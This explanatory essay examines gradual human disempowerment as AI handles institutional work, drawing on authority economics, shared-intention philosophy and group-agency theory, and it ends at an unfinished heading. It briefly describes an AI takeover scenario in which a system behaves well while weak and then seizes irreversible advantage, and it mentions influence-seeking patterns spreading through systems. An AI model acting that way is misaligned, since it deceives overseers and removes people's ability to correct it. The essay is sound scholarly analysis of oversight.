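# Human disempowerment as AI takes over intellectual work: who decides, and who counts as "we"

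## What does it mean for people to lose control without anyone taking it?

In writing on artificial intelligence (AI), human disempowerment means the loss of people's ability to influence outcomes that matter to them. It can happen even as a population grows richer and safer. Much of the literature on AI risk deals with a sudden version, in which an AI system, or a group of people using one, seizes control. Newer work deals with a slow version, in which people lose influence through many separate acts of delegation and replacement, without anyone seizing control. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gave the slow version its name, but the concern is much older.

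People influence large outcomes mostly through institutions, which are lasting arrangements of offices, rules and routines for making decisions and carrying them out. Courts, companies, ministries and town councils are examples. Institutions have always relied on delegation, which means handing a task or a decision to someone, or something, that then acts on one's behalf. AI lets people delegate more kinds of work to machines, now including analysis, drafting, advice and some decisions.

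### A planning committee in three stages

Suppose an ordinary town council has a planning committee of nine elected members, which meets once a month and decides who may build what. A few paid planning officers read the applications, visit the sites and write recommendations.

In the first stage, the officers use an AI system to summarise applications. It reduces a two-hundred-page file, with drawings, a drainage report and eleven letters from neighbours, to a page and a half. The officers still open the file when something in the summary looks odd, and the members still argue about the recommendation. A year later, the officers also have the system rank the applications by how closely they fit the town's development plan. The committee now passes the applications at the top of the list without discussion and spends its evening on those in the middle. In the third stage, the system drafts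 the decisions, with reasons and conditions, and the members approve them in a batch at the start of the meeting. The chair still signs every permission, no law has changed, no member has lost a seat, and nobody has voted to hand planning over to software.

The officers no longer read most of the files and the members no longer weigh them, so people have certainly lost the work of deciding. Whether they have also lost their say in the outcome depends on what would happen if they wanted something else. Suppose the members came to care more about keeping the last shops on the high street. After the first stage, the decisions would almost certainly change, but after the third, that would depend on whether anyone turned the new concern into an instruction that the system followed, and whether anyone would notice if it didn't. The change may also bring benefits, such as quicker and more consistent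 answers for applicants and better buildings for the town.

These losses often occur separately. Someone who hires a builder gives up the work and keeps the say. The residents of a well-run town in the third stage might lose the say and gain the benefit. Kulveit and colleagues call this combination "relative disempowerment" when it happens to a whole economy, with people keeping considerable wealth while their share of influence shrinks. They reserve "absolute disempowerment" for a world in which people struggle to meet even basic needs. Disempowerment itself is the loss of the say. Losing the work may lead to it and losing the benefit may follow from it, but a town can suffer either without being disempowered. One reason the say matters, even to people content with the results, is that a benefit nobody can insist on lasts only as long as whatever happens to produce it.

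### Formal and real authority

Two terms from economics fit the committee's position. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, define formal authority as the right to decide and real authority as effective control over decisions. They observe that shareholders have limited control over their board, that top executives may dominate the board, and that the executives often rubber-stamp whatever the divisions propose.

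Their model shows how the two kinds of authority separate without any trickery. A principal (here, the committee) can approve one project or none. An agent (the officers, or the officers with their software) looks into the options and recommends one. The principal learns what the options are worth with probability E, and the agent learns it with probability e; each can raise its own probability by putting in more effort. The principal's best project is worth B to her. The agent's favourite is worth αB to her on average, where α is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how far their interests agree. If the principal is informed, she picks her own favourite. If only the agent is informed, she accepts the recommendation, because αB is better than nothing and a blind choice of her own could turn out badly. Her expected payoff is

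EB + (1 − E)eαB − g(E),

where g(E) is the cost of her effort. The agent has real authority whenever the middle term applies, which happens with probability (1 − E)e. An uninformed committee that waves the draft through is doing the sensible thing, given what it knows.

The same formula shows that the principal gains less from informing herself as the agent gets better at finding answers. Before subtracting her effort, each unit of E is worth (1 − eα)B to her. In a hypothetical example where α is 0.8, that value is 0.6B if the agent finds the answer half the time (e = 0.5), but only 0.28B if the agent finds it nine times in ten (e = 0.9).

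Aghion and Tirole were writing about human subordinates, and much of their argument concerns an advantage of leaving them alone, since a subordinate who expects to be overruled puts in less effort. Overruling software does not have that effect, so the committee loses this reason for holding back. But its members still have less and less interest in checking the work, and overload and urgency also make them less likely to step in. In one of the paper's examples, the outside members of a thesis jury usually have to accept the thesis if they get involved only once it is finished. In the third stage, the committee members are in that position every month.

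### When delegation keeps power where it was

Delegation is not in itself a loss of power. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, describe delegating to an AI agent as setting the goal and the constraints and leaving the system to work out the means. A driverless taxi would be useless if the passenger had to specify every turn. She gives up control over the braking but keeps control over the destination, which is what she cares about.

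A principal keeps her power over a delegate if she can understand, override and dismiss it. To understand it, she must know enough about what it did to tell when it has gone against her wishes, but she need not be able to do the job as well as it does. She must be able to override it early enough to matter, and without consequences she would be unwilling to accept. To dismiss it, she needs a replacement or the ability to do the work herself. She can have all three powers formally and still be unable to use them.

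The committee meets the conditions easily in the first stage. In the second, its understanding weakens because members see the contested middle of the list and never find out what a wrongly ranked case at the top looked like. By the third, they can still vote a draft down, but they need reasons that would survive an appeal, and the only worked-out reasons they have are the ones in the draft. The town may also have left posts empty when officers retired, and if nobody left can assess a drainage report, the council cannot dismiss the system that does. Margaret Mitchell, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, warns in CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* that people who stop practising a skill lose it, and then depend on the systems even to repair themselves. She offers no measurements there, but the mechanism is clear enough.

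People can lose control without any rule changing if it becomes harder to override the agent they delegated to. Aghion and Tirole consider a principal who lets an agent start work and can stop it later, with some disruption. She steps in only when leaving the agent alone would be worse for her than the disruption, so the agent gets its way in every smaller disagreement. Anything that makes stopping the agent more disruptive, such as a long contract with a supplier, lost staff, or records that only the software can search, lets the agent decide more.

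It is also hard to tell from outside whether a principal has lost control. Aghion and Tirole distinguish rubber-stamping from the conduct of a superior who could intervene but lets small matters go and steps in on important ones. If a committee approves all forty drafts it receives in a quiet month, the minutes don't show whether it was saving its attention for big cases or couldn't tell a good draft from a bad one. It has lost its power only if it couldn't tell, and the approval rate doesn't measure that, because the difference would appear only in cases that did not come up.

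### A loss with no event

Kulveit and colleagues stress that people can gradually lose control without any coordinated power-seeking by AI systems, even while every system does what its instructions specify. In the planning committee's case, somebody sponsored each step for a decent reason, and there was no culprit and no moment when somebody could have shut the system down. The familiar story of an AI takeover has both, because a system with its own aims behaves well while it is still weak enough to shut down, then acts abruptly to gain an advantage that nobody can reverse.

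The objection that free choices cannot add up to a loss of control is often right for one person managing her own affairs. If she handed the work over bit by bit and could have stopped at any point, she got what she chose. The objection is weaker for an institution, because different people make the choices. One officer bought the summarising tool, a manager left a vacancy open, and a councillor proposed batch approval so that everyone could get home by ten, but nobody chose the combined result. Still, as long as the committee can understand the software's work, override it and stop using the software, it has lost nothing that it cannot take back, however much of the work the software does. A claim of gradual disempowerment therefore needs evidence that those conditions have failed, or are failing, in an actual institution, and a count of tasks handed over does not show that.

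### The idea before 2025

In *Bureaucracy*, written in the early twentieth century, the German sociologist Max Weber described rulers who could not control their own officials. He argued that a political ruler is an amateur facing trained experts, whether that ruler is a king, a parliament or the people voting in referendums. Frederick the Great issued angry decrees to abolish serfdom, and his officials ignored them. Rulers could partly remedy this by having experts check one another. Dismissing the officials was not a solution, Weber thought, because once a bureaucracy exists, the people it governs cannot improvise a substitute for its training and habits.

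Weber also cautioned that being indispensable does not confer power, or else slaves would have ruled every economy that depended on them. Similarly, a town's dependence on its planning software does not mean that the software rules the town. A bureaucracy works for whoever controls its top posts, so an occupying army need only replace the senior officials. The control that committee members lose may therefore pass to a supplier, the mayor, the officers who set the ranking criteria, or no one in particular.

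In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) argued that people could lose control of machines that act faster than people can understand them. Machines that played draughts could already beat their own programmer after ten to twenty hours of learning. Wiener granted that people might in principle eventually understand any machine they build, but they might do so long after it had finished its task. The owner of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output might go bankrupt on unsold bottles before he learned that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener compared this to ataxia, in which a patient's muscles work but he cannot stand because he gets no signal of where his limbs are. A committee that can veto a machine's decisions but doesn't know when to do so has a similar problem.

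Wiener also used slaves as an example, but his example doesn't contradict Weber's because it concerns an adviser rather than a labour force. He supposed that a clever Greek philosopher owned by a duller Roman must often have directed his master's actions. The master's ignorance gives the adviser influence, a result Aghion and Tirole reached almost forty years later. AI systems that draft and recommend are much more like the philosopher than like a slave labourer.

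By 2016 governments were using algorithms in public decisions, and the legal philosopher John Danaher asked in *The threat of algocracy* (2016) whether such decisions can remain legitimate. He was rather pessimistic, concluding that these processes may narrow people's opportunities to take part. Among AI safety researchers, an early statement of the problem was Paul Christiano's essay *What failure looks like* (2019). In the passages that Kulveit and colleagues quote, Christiano expects machine learning to make people better at getting what they can measure, with a slow-rolling catastrophe as a possible result. A planning committee, for example, would make faster decisions and lose fewer appeals, which are easy to count, at the expense of how pleasant the high street is, which is hard to measure. Only part of the failure he describes is gradual, since he also expects patterns that seek influence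 to spread through such systems and end in sudden breakdowns. Critch and Russell (2023) described a gradual handover of control under competitive pressure, and Kasirzadeh (2024) contrasted accumulating AI risks with decisive ones. In 2025 Kulveit and colleagues drew these ideas together and extended them to the economy, culture and the state, arguing that institutions have served people largely because they could not run without people.

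### Who operates, and who are "we"?

Whether people still run an institution depends on who its operator is, meaning whoever does the work of forming its judgements, making its decisions and carrying them out. In the first stage, the officers and members plainly operate the planning committee. In the third, they still hold their offices but software does most of the judging and writing, so holding office doesn't settle whether they still run the committee or only attend it.

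In the town, "people" covers nine members, a handful of officers, the applicants, and thousands of residents who have never read a planning file and have always had their say through elections and letters of objection. Weber doubted that the people as a mass ever govern a large association. He thought that what changes is how they select its leaders and how much public opinion influences its administration. If the members have lost their say to two officers who adjust the ranking, power has moved from some people to others. Calling that a loss for "us" assumes that the town was a "we", a body able to decide things together, and it is not obvious what makes it one.

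## When do many people form a "we" that can decide?

Sharing a council and a postcode doesn't make a town's residents a body that can decide anything. Philosophers who study how people act together usually start with much smaller groups. In a standard example devised by John Searle and discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency*, people are sitting in a park when it starts to rain, and each of them runs to a shelter in the middle. On another day, the same people are a dance company and make the same movements as part of a piece set in that park. They run to the shelter together only in the second case, though an onlooker might see no difference.

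Coordination can't separate the two cases, because the people caught in the rain also take care not to collide. Butterfill (2025), in *Three strategies for shared intention*, imagines unsociable people washing dishes side by side in a cramped kitchen. They anticipate each other's movements and work around them, but each is only doing his own washing-up. A common aim isn't enough either, even if everyone knows about it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality* (2013), two people each intend to visit the Taj Mahal tomorrow and know of each other's plan, but don't intend to go together.

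Townspeople who each want the last shops on the high street to survive, and who know that their neighbours want it too, are in the same position as those two visitors. They were never able to decide jointly what happens to the shops, so they can't lose that ability, though each of them can lose influence over the outcome.

### What each person has to intend

A shared intention seems to be more than a sum of private ones, yet each person has only her own mind to intend with. Michael Bratman tries to resolve this with ordinary individual intentions, by putting the togetherness into what those intentions are about. In one version of his account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reproduces, Ann and Ben intend to paint a house together if and only if three conditions hold:

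1. Ann intends that they paint it, and Ben intends that they paint it.
2. Each intends that they do so because of both intentions and in accordance with them, by way of detailed plans that mesh.
3. All of this is common knowledge between them, which means roughly that it is out in the open.

Ann and Ben's plans don't mesh if she means to paint the whole house green and he means to paint it purple. But people can share an intention for different reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of rival parties that pass a law together, each for reasons the other finds unacceptable. A planning committee could share an intention to save the high street even if one member was thinking of pensioners without cars and another of the council's income.

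David Velleman objected that a person can only intend what she thinks is hers to settle. If Ann can settle whether she and Ben paint the house, Ben has no say and the activity isn't shared. Bratman replied that people often intend things that depend on more than themselves. Someone can intend to sunbathe this afternoon if she can reasonably predict that the sun will shine, and Ann can intend that they paint the house if she can reasonably predict that Ben will intend it too. This reply is plausible for two people who talk to each other, but much less so for a resident of a large town, who has little idea what thousands of strangers intend and whose own intention makes almost no difference to theirs.

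Critics also find the account circular, because intending "that we paint the house together" already uses the idea of togetherness that the account should explain. Bratman can answer that the joint activity consists in each person adjusting to what the other intends and does. But it is not clear that people could adjust in the right way without already thinking of themselves as a "we". Butterfill notes that after three decades, no published counterexample to Bratman's conditions has convinced most philosophers.

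Searle thought that no collection of "I intend" could add up to "we intend". He was arguing against Raimo Tuomela and Miller's account, in which a person intends to do her part, believes that the conditions for success hold, and believes that the others believe it too. Searle imagined a graduating class at a business school whose members have all read Adam Smith. Each intends to pursue his own selfish interests and believes that this is his part in helping humanity, through the invisible hand. They seem to meet the conditions, but they aren't cooperating. Searle concluded that the "we-intention" is a basic kind of attitude. When dancers run to a shelter as part of a piece, each dancer's intention to run derives from the thought "we are performing this piece".

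Searle also held that we-intentions exist entirely inside individual heads. A man could intend that "we" push a stalled car even if the other person is only stretching his calves against it, or if the first man is hallucinating and nobody else is there. That may describe his state of mind correctly, but it leaves out some relation between two people that makes them a "we". Nine committee members could each have a sincere we-intention and be wrong about the other eight.

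In his later work, Tuomela distinguished between holding an attitude as a private person (the "I-mode") and holding it as a member of a group (the "we-mode"). A councillor who opposes a petrol station because it would spoil the view from her kitchen is thinking in the I-mode. She is thinking in the we-mode if she opposes it because the committee has adopted a plan that rules it out and she regards herself as bound by that plan. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Tuomela's account faces a charge of circularity much like the one against Bratman, since people must already have a group in view to think as its members. Tuomela answered that he wanted to show what acting as a group consists in, and had never meant to explain it in terms of something simpler. That is a fair defence, but it makes his account less useful for telling when a crowd has become a group.

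### What people owe each other

Gilbert (1990) argues in *Walking Together* that accounts built on personal goals leave out the fact that people who act together owe each other something. She builds her example in stages. Sue Jones is walking alone when Jack Smith begins to walk beside her. She would like to get to know him, and he would like to walk with her. Next, these wishes become obvious to them both. They may even tell each other that their goal is to go on walking in the other's company. But if Jack now draws ahead, Sue has no special standing to complain. She may have expected him to wait, and may think him foolish or inconsiderate, but they have not established that he owes it to her to wait.

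The situation changes if Jack asks Sue whether she would mind him joining her, and she says that it would be nice. If he then draws ahead, she can tell him to slow down, and both will understand that she is entitled to. Gilbert explains the difference by what she later called a joint commitment. Each person openly expresses willingness to pursue the goal with the other, as if they were parts of a single body, and once both have done so, both become bound at the same time. Neither can cancel the commitment alone, and each owes it to the other to keep it. Gilbert calls people bound in this way a "plural subject". In *A Simple Theory of Acting Together*, Gilbert (2022) still holds that anyone who wants to leave early needs the others to agree.

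Bratman agrees that people who act together usually have obligations to each other, but he thinks these come from an ordinary moral principle about living up to expectations that one has deliberately created. To show that people can act together without such obligations, he describes a pillager and a lazy plunderer who raid a village together, though the pillager surely has no right to more diligent plundering from his partner. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gilbert replies that the plunderer does owe him this, in a sense of "owe" that is not moral. She and Bratman disagree largely about whether such a sense exists. Experiments haven't settled the matter. Butterfill cites work by Gomez-Lavin and Rachar, who took it as evidence that everyday thinking has the features Gilbert describes, but another researcher challenged their interpretation, and a study Butterfill co-authored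 produced results that seem to differ from theirs.

Gilbert's test is useful for a small institution even if her theory is wrong. For a planning committee, the test is whether the other members would feel entitled to object if one of them stopped reading the files. If nobody reads the files any more and nobody would feel entitled to object, reading them has probably stopped being a joint undertaking, even though the members still meet every month.

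Gilbert's theory is weakest when applied to whole political societies, which she wants it to cover. Two walkers can easily signal their willingness to each other, but most residents of a town have never done so. If nobody can leave a joint commitment without the agreement of the rest, a single stubborn citizen could apparently hold everyone else to the social contract. Residents' use of "we" is weak evidence of a joint commitment. Jansen (2018), in *We are no Plural Subject*, argues that the word simply refers to several people, whether or not any commitment unites them.

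Perhaps no single account is right for every group. Butterfill points out that two people facing a pile of dishes could read any of these theories, decide to live by it, and become good at it. The theory would then be at least partly true of them. He admits that this seems to allow any coherent theory, and he is not satisfied with stopping there.

### Groups with a view of their own

Courts, companies and councils are harder to explain by comparing them to people walking together, because most of their members never chose each other and many have only a vague idea of what the whole body is doing. List and Pettit (2011), in *Group agency*, argue that some organised groups are nevertheless real agents, over and above the individuals who compose them. They define an agent as anything with representations of how things are, motivations about how things should be, and the ability to process and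 act on both. A planning committee's representations would include its recorded finding that a certain road floods, and its motivations would include the aims in the town's development plan. It acts on both by voting and issuing permissions.

Pettit adds that an agent must be at least minimally rational. Its beliefs and intentions must be consistent, it must accept what follows from them, and it must form a view on whatever bears on its aims. A group that votes on each question as it arises can fail to meet this standard even if every member is consistent.

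Suppose three judges hear a claim for damages. The defendant is liable only if there was a valid contract and he breached it. Judge 3 thinks the defendant did what the contract forbade, but that the contract was never valid.

| | Was there a contract? | Did the defendant breach it? | Is he liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
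| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge's row is consistent, but the majority row at the bottom isn't. The court finds by majority vote that there was a contract and that the defendant breached it, but also that he isn't liable. Legal scholars called this the doctrinal paradox, and philosophers who extended it to all kinds of groups call it the discursive dilemma.

Adding more judges would not remove the problem. If a share *a* of the members accepts one premise and a share *b* accepts the other, the share that accepts both may be as low as *a* + *b* − 1. With two-thirds support for each premise, that is only one-third. A majority for the conclusion is guaranteed only if *a* + *b* is more than 3/2, for example if over three-quarters of the members accept each premise. With three premises, each can have two-thirds support even if no member accepts all three. The Stanford Encyclopedia of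 Philosophy gives an example in which three colleagues will take the train from the airport only if it is safe enough, quick enough and scenic enough. Each colleague rejects a different one of these premises, so all three oppose taking the train, yet every premise passes by two votes to one.

The court can restore consistency in more than one way. If it votes only on liability, the defendant wins, but the court can't support that result with reasons a majority accepts. If it votes on the premises and draws the conclusion from them, he loses, although two of the three judges think he should win. The judges might also take a straw vote, notice the conflict, and argue until one of them changes her vote. Every consistent outcome overrides the original majority on at least one question. Since the verdict can depend on the procedure even if no judge changes her mind, whoever chooses the procedure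 has power over the verdict.

A court that heard one case and then dissolved could avoid the problem by voting directly on liability, but a lasting institution can't avoid it so easily, because its new decisions can conflict with its earlier ones. Suppose the nine members of the planning committee fall into three blocs of three. In March they vote on whether the town needs two hundred more homes, and in April on whether the old dairy is the only site that could take them. All nine accept that if both things are true, the committee should allow homes at the dairy. One bloc votes yes both times, another only in March, and the third only in April, so each motion passes by six votes to three. In May a builder applies to put the homes at the dairy, and the six members who voted against one of the motions oppose the application. If the committee refuses it, the builder can appeal by citing the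 March and April votes in the committee's minutes.

The committee can approve the homes or reopen one of its earlier findings, but it can't just take a fresh vote every month and still be relied on. It has to "collectivise reason", in Pettit's term, by checking its judgements against each other and letting past ones constrain new ones, even if most members would now prefer something else.

### How "the institution decided" and "we decided" come apart

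A group that reasons in this way can hold a view that most of its members reject, or even all of them, as with the train. It can also outlast them. Butterfill illustrates this with protesters who form a barrier across an entrance. The barrier consists only of protesters, but it survives when one of them goes home and another takes his place. "We" in the plural sense means just the particular people who first linked arms, not something beyond them that could continue without one of them. A group agent is more like the barrier. If a planning committee granted a permission thirty years ago, the permission is still the committee's even if all the members from that time have left.

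The two are probably connected at the start. Townsend (2013), in *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency*, raises a puzzle for Pettit's view that a set of people becomes a group agent by undertaking to reason as one. It is hard to see how they could do this unless they were already an agent. A natural answer is that the founders need only a shared intention of the kind Bratman describes. A handful of people can agree to set up a committee with rules and a record, and the committee can continue long after they are gone. Their successors need much less. Pettit (2023) includes "individual acquiescence" among the elements of group agency, and a clerk who issues permissions can acquiesce in the committee's aims without sharing them.

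An institution can decide something that the people in it have not jointly decided. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a graduate student who works on rockets because the United States is funding physics to win the space race. He belongs to the country and his work serves its aim, but he cares about his career and his mortgage, and not at all about the race. People can also jointly decide something that their institution has not. All nine councillors on a planning committee might agree over a drink to save a shop, and each might feel entitled to rebuke a colleague who later backed out. The committee still would not have decided anything, because nobody had called a meeting.

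None of these cases involves a machine, so a gap between what an institution decides and what its members want is weak evidence that they have lost control of it. If the committee approves the homes at the dairy against the wishes of six members, they may have accepted that result to keep the record consistent. They still have a say if they can see which earlier finding led to the approval and can reopen that finding.

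### Are groups agents, or only "as if"?

Many philosophers doubt that groups literally have beliefs or intentions. One reason, given in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality*, is that groups don't appear to have minds or brains. Anthony Quinton treated talk of a group's attitudes as shorthand for the attitudes of its members. Even Tuomela, who wrote at length about how groups work, held that they are agents and persons "only in a metaphorical sense".

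The discursive dilemma is a good answer to Quinton, because a court that finds a defendant liable when two of its three judges conclude otherwise is not summarising its members' conclusions. It is less effective against sceptics who look at how the group keeps itself consistent. Suppose four of the six councillors who oppose the homes at the dairy vote for them anyway, because they want the committee to stand by its record. Their intentions and those of the three supporters fully explain the approval. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises this objection to Pettit, but adds that the objection assumes a good deal about how to explain a group's rationality.

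Defenders of group agency don't claim that groups exist independently of their members. In *Group agency and social ontology*, List says that group agency has "individualistic" foundations, but that good social science often has to ascribe intentional states to groups. Someone trying to predict the committee's vote in May would do better to read its minutes than to ask the members what they thought of the dairy. But usefulness for prediction is a weak test of agency. Butterfill observes that when financiers all rush to exploit the same tax loophole, it can look as if a single many-handed beast were ravaging the state's finances. Economists and biologists apply the same models of preference and choice to countries, firms and bacteria. List and Pettit's stricter requirement, that a group manage its own judgements over time, gives a reason to treat a court differently from a crowd.

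The dispute matters less than it might seem to the question of who is in charge, because on either view one can ask which people were behind a council's decision. If the sceptics are right, the decision comes down to what certain people intended and did. If List and Pettit are right, the council still acts only through its members and its rules, though perhaps none of its members wanted the result. However, neither the definition of a group agent nor the rule that makes a court consistent requires the members to be human, and Ruili Wang argues in *Collective Agency and Intentionality*, published in Philosophies, that people and machines can make up such an agent together.

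## Can an AI system be part of the group that decides?

Suppose a housing association, a non-profit landlord, has a nine-seat board that decides on rents, repairs and new homes. An AI system could work with this board in at least four roles. It is an instrument if it forecasts next year's repair bill and the board uses the figure. It is an adviser if it recommends raising rents by three per cent and gives reasons. It is a member's representative if it votes for a board member who is in hospital, based on what it knows of her views. It is a member if it holds one of the nine seats and casts its own vote.

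The board can ignore an instrument's forecast or an adviser's recommendation without breaking its rules, but it has to count the vote of a representative or a member. An adviser, unlike an instrument, takes a position on the question before the board, so people can disagree with it about what the rents should be. A system that votes is a representative only if the woman in hospital can phone in and change its vote or withdraw it. It is a member if nobody can change its vote and the board can remove it only in the way it would remove anyone else.

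A system's role on paper may differ from its role in practice. If the board always adopts the rent the system recommends, the system is formally an adviser but has what Aghion and Tirole call real authority. If the woman in hospital never asks how her representative voted, it can vote as freely as a member. And if the supplier can rewrite the system before each meeting, the supplier controls the vote that comes with the ninth seat.

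Philosophers have only recently begun to ask whether an AI system could be a full member of a group. In July 2025, the Institute for Ethics in AI held a workshop at Oxford University, *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency*, on this question and on how an AI member might affect a group's obligations.

### What theories of shared intention require of a member

Instruments and advisers pose no problem for these theories, because the nine people share the intention and use the system to carry it out. A representative is slightly harder to fit, because Bratman requires that the participants' plans mesh and that this is common knowledge among them. If the woman in hospital doesn't know what the system is agreeing to in her name, the other eight are adjusting to its plans rather than hers.

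To be a member on Bratman's account, the system would have to intend that the board set the rents, intend this partly because the others do, and fit its plans to theirs. *Cognitive Integration for Hybrid Collective Agency* (2025), which defends mixed groups of people and machines, claims that traditional theories, including Bratman's, exclude AI because they rest on shared consciousness. That seems unfair to Bratman, whose conditions don't mention consciousness. They require states that play a certain role in planning, and an AI system might have those. The openness requirement may be harder to meet, since the other members would need to be able to tell what the system intends.

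Searle's theory leaves less room for an AI member, because he treats the we-intention as a basic biological phenomenon. He also allows that a person can have a we-intention by mistake, so eight people could sincerely think of the system as one of "us" and be wrong. Tuomela's we-mode, in which a person reasons as a member of the group and sets private interests aside, might suit a machine surprisingly well. A system built to reason only from the association's charter has no private interests to set aside, though it might follow the charter without regarding itself as bound by it.

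Gilbert's theory is the hardest for an AI system to satisfy, because the parties to a joint commitment must be able to owe each other something and to be rebuked by the others. The eight people could complain to a system that had stopped reading the files, and it would probably apologise. But no party can cancel a joint commitment alone, whereas the supplier could end the system's part in it with a software update, without asking the board. When a human member lets the others down, they have a complaint against her, but here their complaint would seem to be against the supplier. Even *Cognitive Integration for Hybrid Collective Agency* grants that a mixed group needs something analogous to joint commitment to bind its members, and that imposing rules on a machine doesn't provide it.

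### Companies as a precedent

Machines qualify as agents much more easily under functional theories, which define an agent by what it does rather than what it is made of. List (2021), in *Group agency and artificial intelligence*, pointed out that companies and AI systems are both non-human agents that pursue goals and make a difference to the social world. If a company can be an agent without a brain, lacking one doesn't rule out an AI system. List tentatively concluded that AI systems, like companies, might under certain conditions qualify as responsible moral agents with limited rights. He would allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if their makers had engineered them to work as moral agents or some arrangement transferred the liability to someone else.

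The parallel between AI systems and companies is only as strong as the case that companies are agents. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, recounts an objection by the philosopher Velasquez, who held that a company's actions always originate in its members. The members have conscious minds in which intentions literally exist, while the company has intentions only in an "as if" sense. If he is right, companies are a poor precedent, because an AI system acting alone has no members to supply its intentions. Velasquez could accept List's point that social science often has to treat groups as agents and still say that the intentions belong to the people in them.

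List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, extends the comparison to making choices. In his view, anything has free will if it meets three conditions:

1. It acts towards goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
2. It has more than one course of action open to it.
3. Those beliefs and desires are what make the difference to what it does.

List illustrates the last condition with a vote in a committee. His intention to vote yes controls his arm if the arm would have stayed down without that intention, and would also go up with it in similar circumstances. For an AI system, the test is whether its goals and its picture of the world explain its actions better than a description of the underlying algorithm does. It doesn't matter to List whether the algorithm is deterministic, because even a deterministic system can have several options when described in terms of goals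 and choices.

List ascribes free will only where describing a system in terms of choice is clearly better than describing it without. A chess computer fails this test because it can be described equally well as a rule that takes each position on the board to the next. The same test is a fairly good way to tell an adviser from an instrument. The program that forecasts the repair bill is an instrument, like the chess computer, but a system that weighs the tenants' hardship against the state of the roofs may be an adviser.

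One objection is that language models give inconsistent answers to different users or to different wordings, which suggests that they have no stable beliefs. List replies, following Levinstein and Herrmann, that accurate beliefs may well help a system predict text, so whether it has them is largely an empirical question. A board would have to settle that question before giving the system a seat, because a member whose view on rents depends on how the chair words the motion doesn't really have a view. Sven Nyholm also objects that machines act only as part of collaborations that people initiate, supervise and manage. List compares a system waiting for a prompt to a hibernating animal, whose agency is temporarily dormant. This is a reasonable reply about prompting, since human board members also do little until they receive an agenda. But it doesn't address supervision, which would make the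 system a representative of whoever supervises it.

Moral responsibility requires a capacity for moral thought as well as free will, and List doesn't claim otherwise. Free will also isn't enough to make someone a member of the group that decides. For example, a consultant whom the board hires to review its rents makes her own choices but has no seat on the board.

### Groups made of people and machines

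An outsider can help settle what a group intends. Brouwer, Ferrario and Porello, in *Hybrid collective intentionality*, give the examples of a coach who chooses a football team's captain and a law firm that responds to a company's legal troubles on its behalf. To find out what a group believes and wants, they imagine an ideal interpreter who knows all the physical facts, everything the group does and its situation. The interpreter looks for the beliefs and desires that would make the group's behaviour most rational. She must also work out the group's structure, which determines whose acts count as the group's and what information counts as its evidence. This procedure doesn't require the group's parts to be human, so the interpreter could find that the housing association's intentions depend partly on its AI adviser, even though the adviser has no vote.

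*Cognitive Integration for Hybrid Collective Agency* proposes that people and AI systems can together form a "functional hybrid collective agent". They must share goals, each contribute abilities the other lacks, and keep adjusting to each other reliably. In one of the paper's examples, a radiologist learns to read an AI system's confidence levels and typical errors, and the system improves through her feedback.

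Critics of such proposals warn of "cognitive bloat". If whatever contributes to a result is part of the agent, then the mind of a scholar who looks things up while writing an article extends to the servers of Google and Wikipedia. The paper answers that a component counts only if it is inseparable from the way the whole processes information, and indispensable to it. This excludes the search engine, but it seems to exclude ordinary members as well. A board of nine can still decide when any one member is ill, so no single member is indispensable. Conversely, the association may be unable to work without its accounting software, which nobody would call a member.

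A second objection is that AI lacks practical reason, the human capacity to act from values, context and lived experience. A sentencing system can process precedents but arguably can't grasp the weight of a defendant's remorse. The reply is that human judges also infer remorse from signs, with plenty of bias, and that acting together requires the parties to respond to each other reliably, which they can do without sharing experiences. This is a fair point about coordination but less convincing about decisions on what to value, and the paper partly concedes this by leaving those decisions to the people. The human side of its hybrid agents controls the goals and can adjust the machine's behaviour. A machine in that position is closer to a representative than to a member, if the test is who can change the vote.

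### A definition that ignores what the members are

*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) counts a group as an agent if treating it as one correctly predicts its behaviour, including after someone changes the circumstances. This test does not consider what goes on inside the members.

Their definition compares two models. The detailed model M contains every individual, and the simple model M* contains the group as a single decision-maker. One translation, τ, turns detailed outcomes into simple ones. Another, ω, turns a change made to the individuals into a change made to the group. The simple model is valid if, for every change y that ω covers,

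P(τ(V) in M after y) = P(V* in M* after ω(y)),

where V and V* stand for what happens in each model and P is its probability distribution. In other words, one gets the same answer by working out what all the individuals would do and then summarising it as by summarising first and reasoning about the group alone. The group is an agent if, in a valid simple model, it responds rationally to some set of preferences. Since anything at all can pass for an agent that is indifferent to every outcome, Jørgensen and colleagues add that its way of choosing must change in at least some circumstances.

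They apply this to a common two-part design in machine learning. An "actor" picks actions that a "critic" will score highly, and the critic tries only to predict rewards accurately. They prove for a simple one-step case that the pair behaves exactly like a single agent that aims at the reward, even though neither part does. A collective can therefore have a goal that none of its parts has.

They also simulated five countries, with 1,000 citizens in total, who voted on how much pollution to allow, and tested whether treating each country as an agent could predict the results. They changed the citizens' preferences and compared the predictions with a baseline that assumed no change. When each country adopted the median vote, the error was 88.6% lower than the baseline's. It was 95% lower under a scheme that uses payments to make citizens report their preferences honestly, though the scheme's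 mathematics guaranteed a good fit. When a randomly chosen citizen decided for each country, the error was 9.3% higher than the baseline's, partly because no model could have predicted which citizen would be chosen.

Jørgensen and colleagues also prove that some groups are not agents in any interesting sense. This holds when every part keeps applying the same rule however the rest of the situation changes, and the simple model keeps all the information that the group acts on. For example, nine fixed formulas for setting rents, which nobody adjusts when conditions change, would not form an agent however elaborate they were.

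The definition applies whether or not the parts are people, and it does not include a concept of membership. The critic contributes to the pair's behaviour, but the simple model does not include the critic.

### Replacing a board of nine

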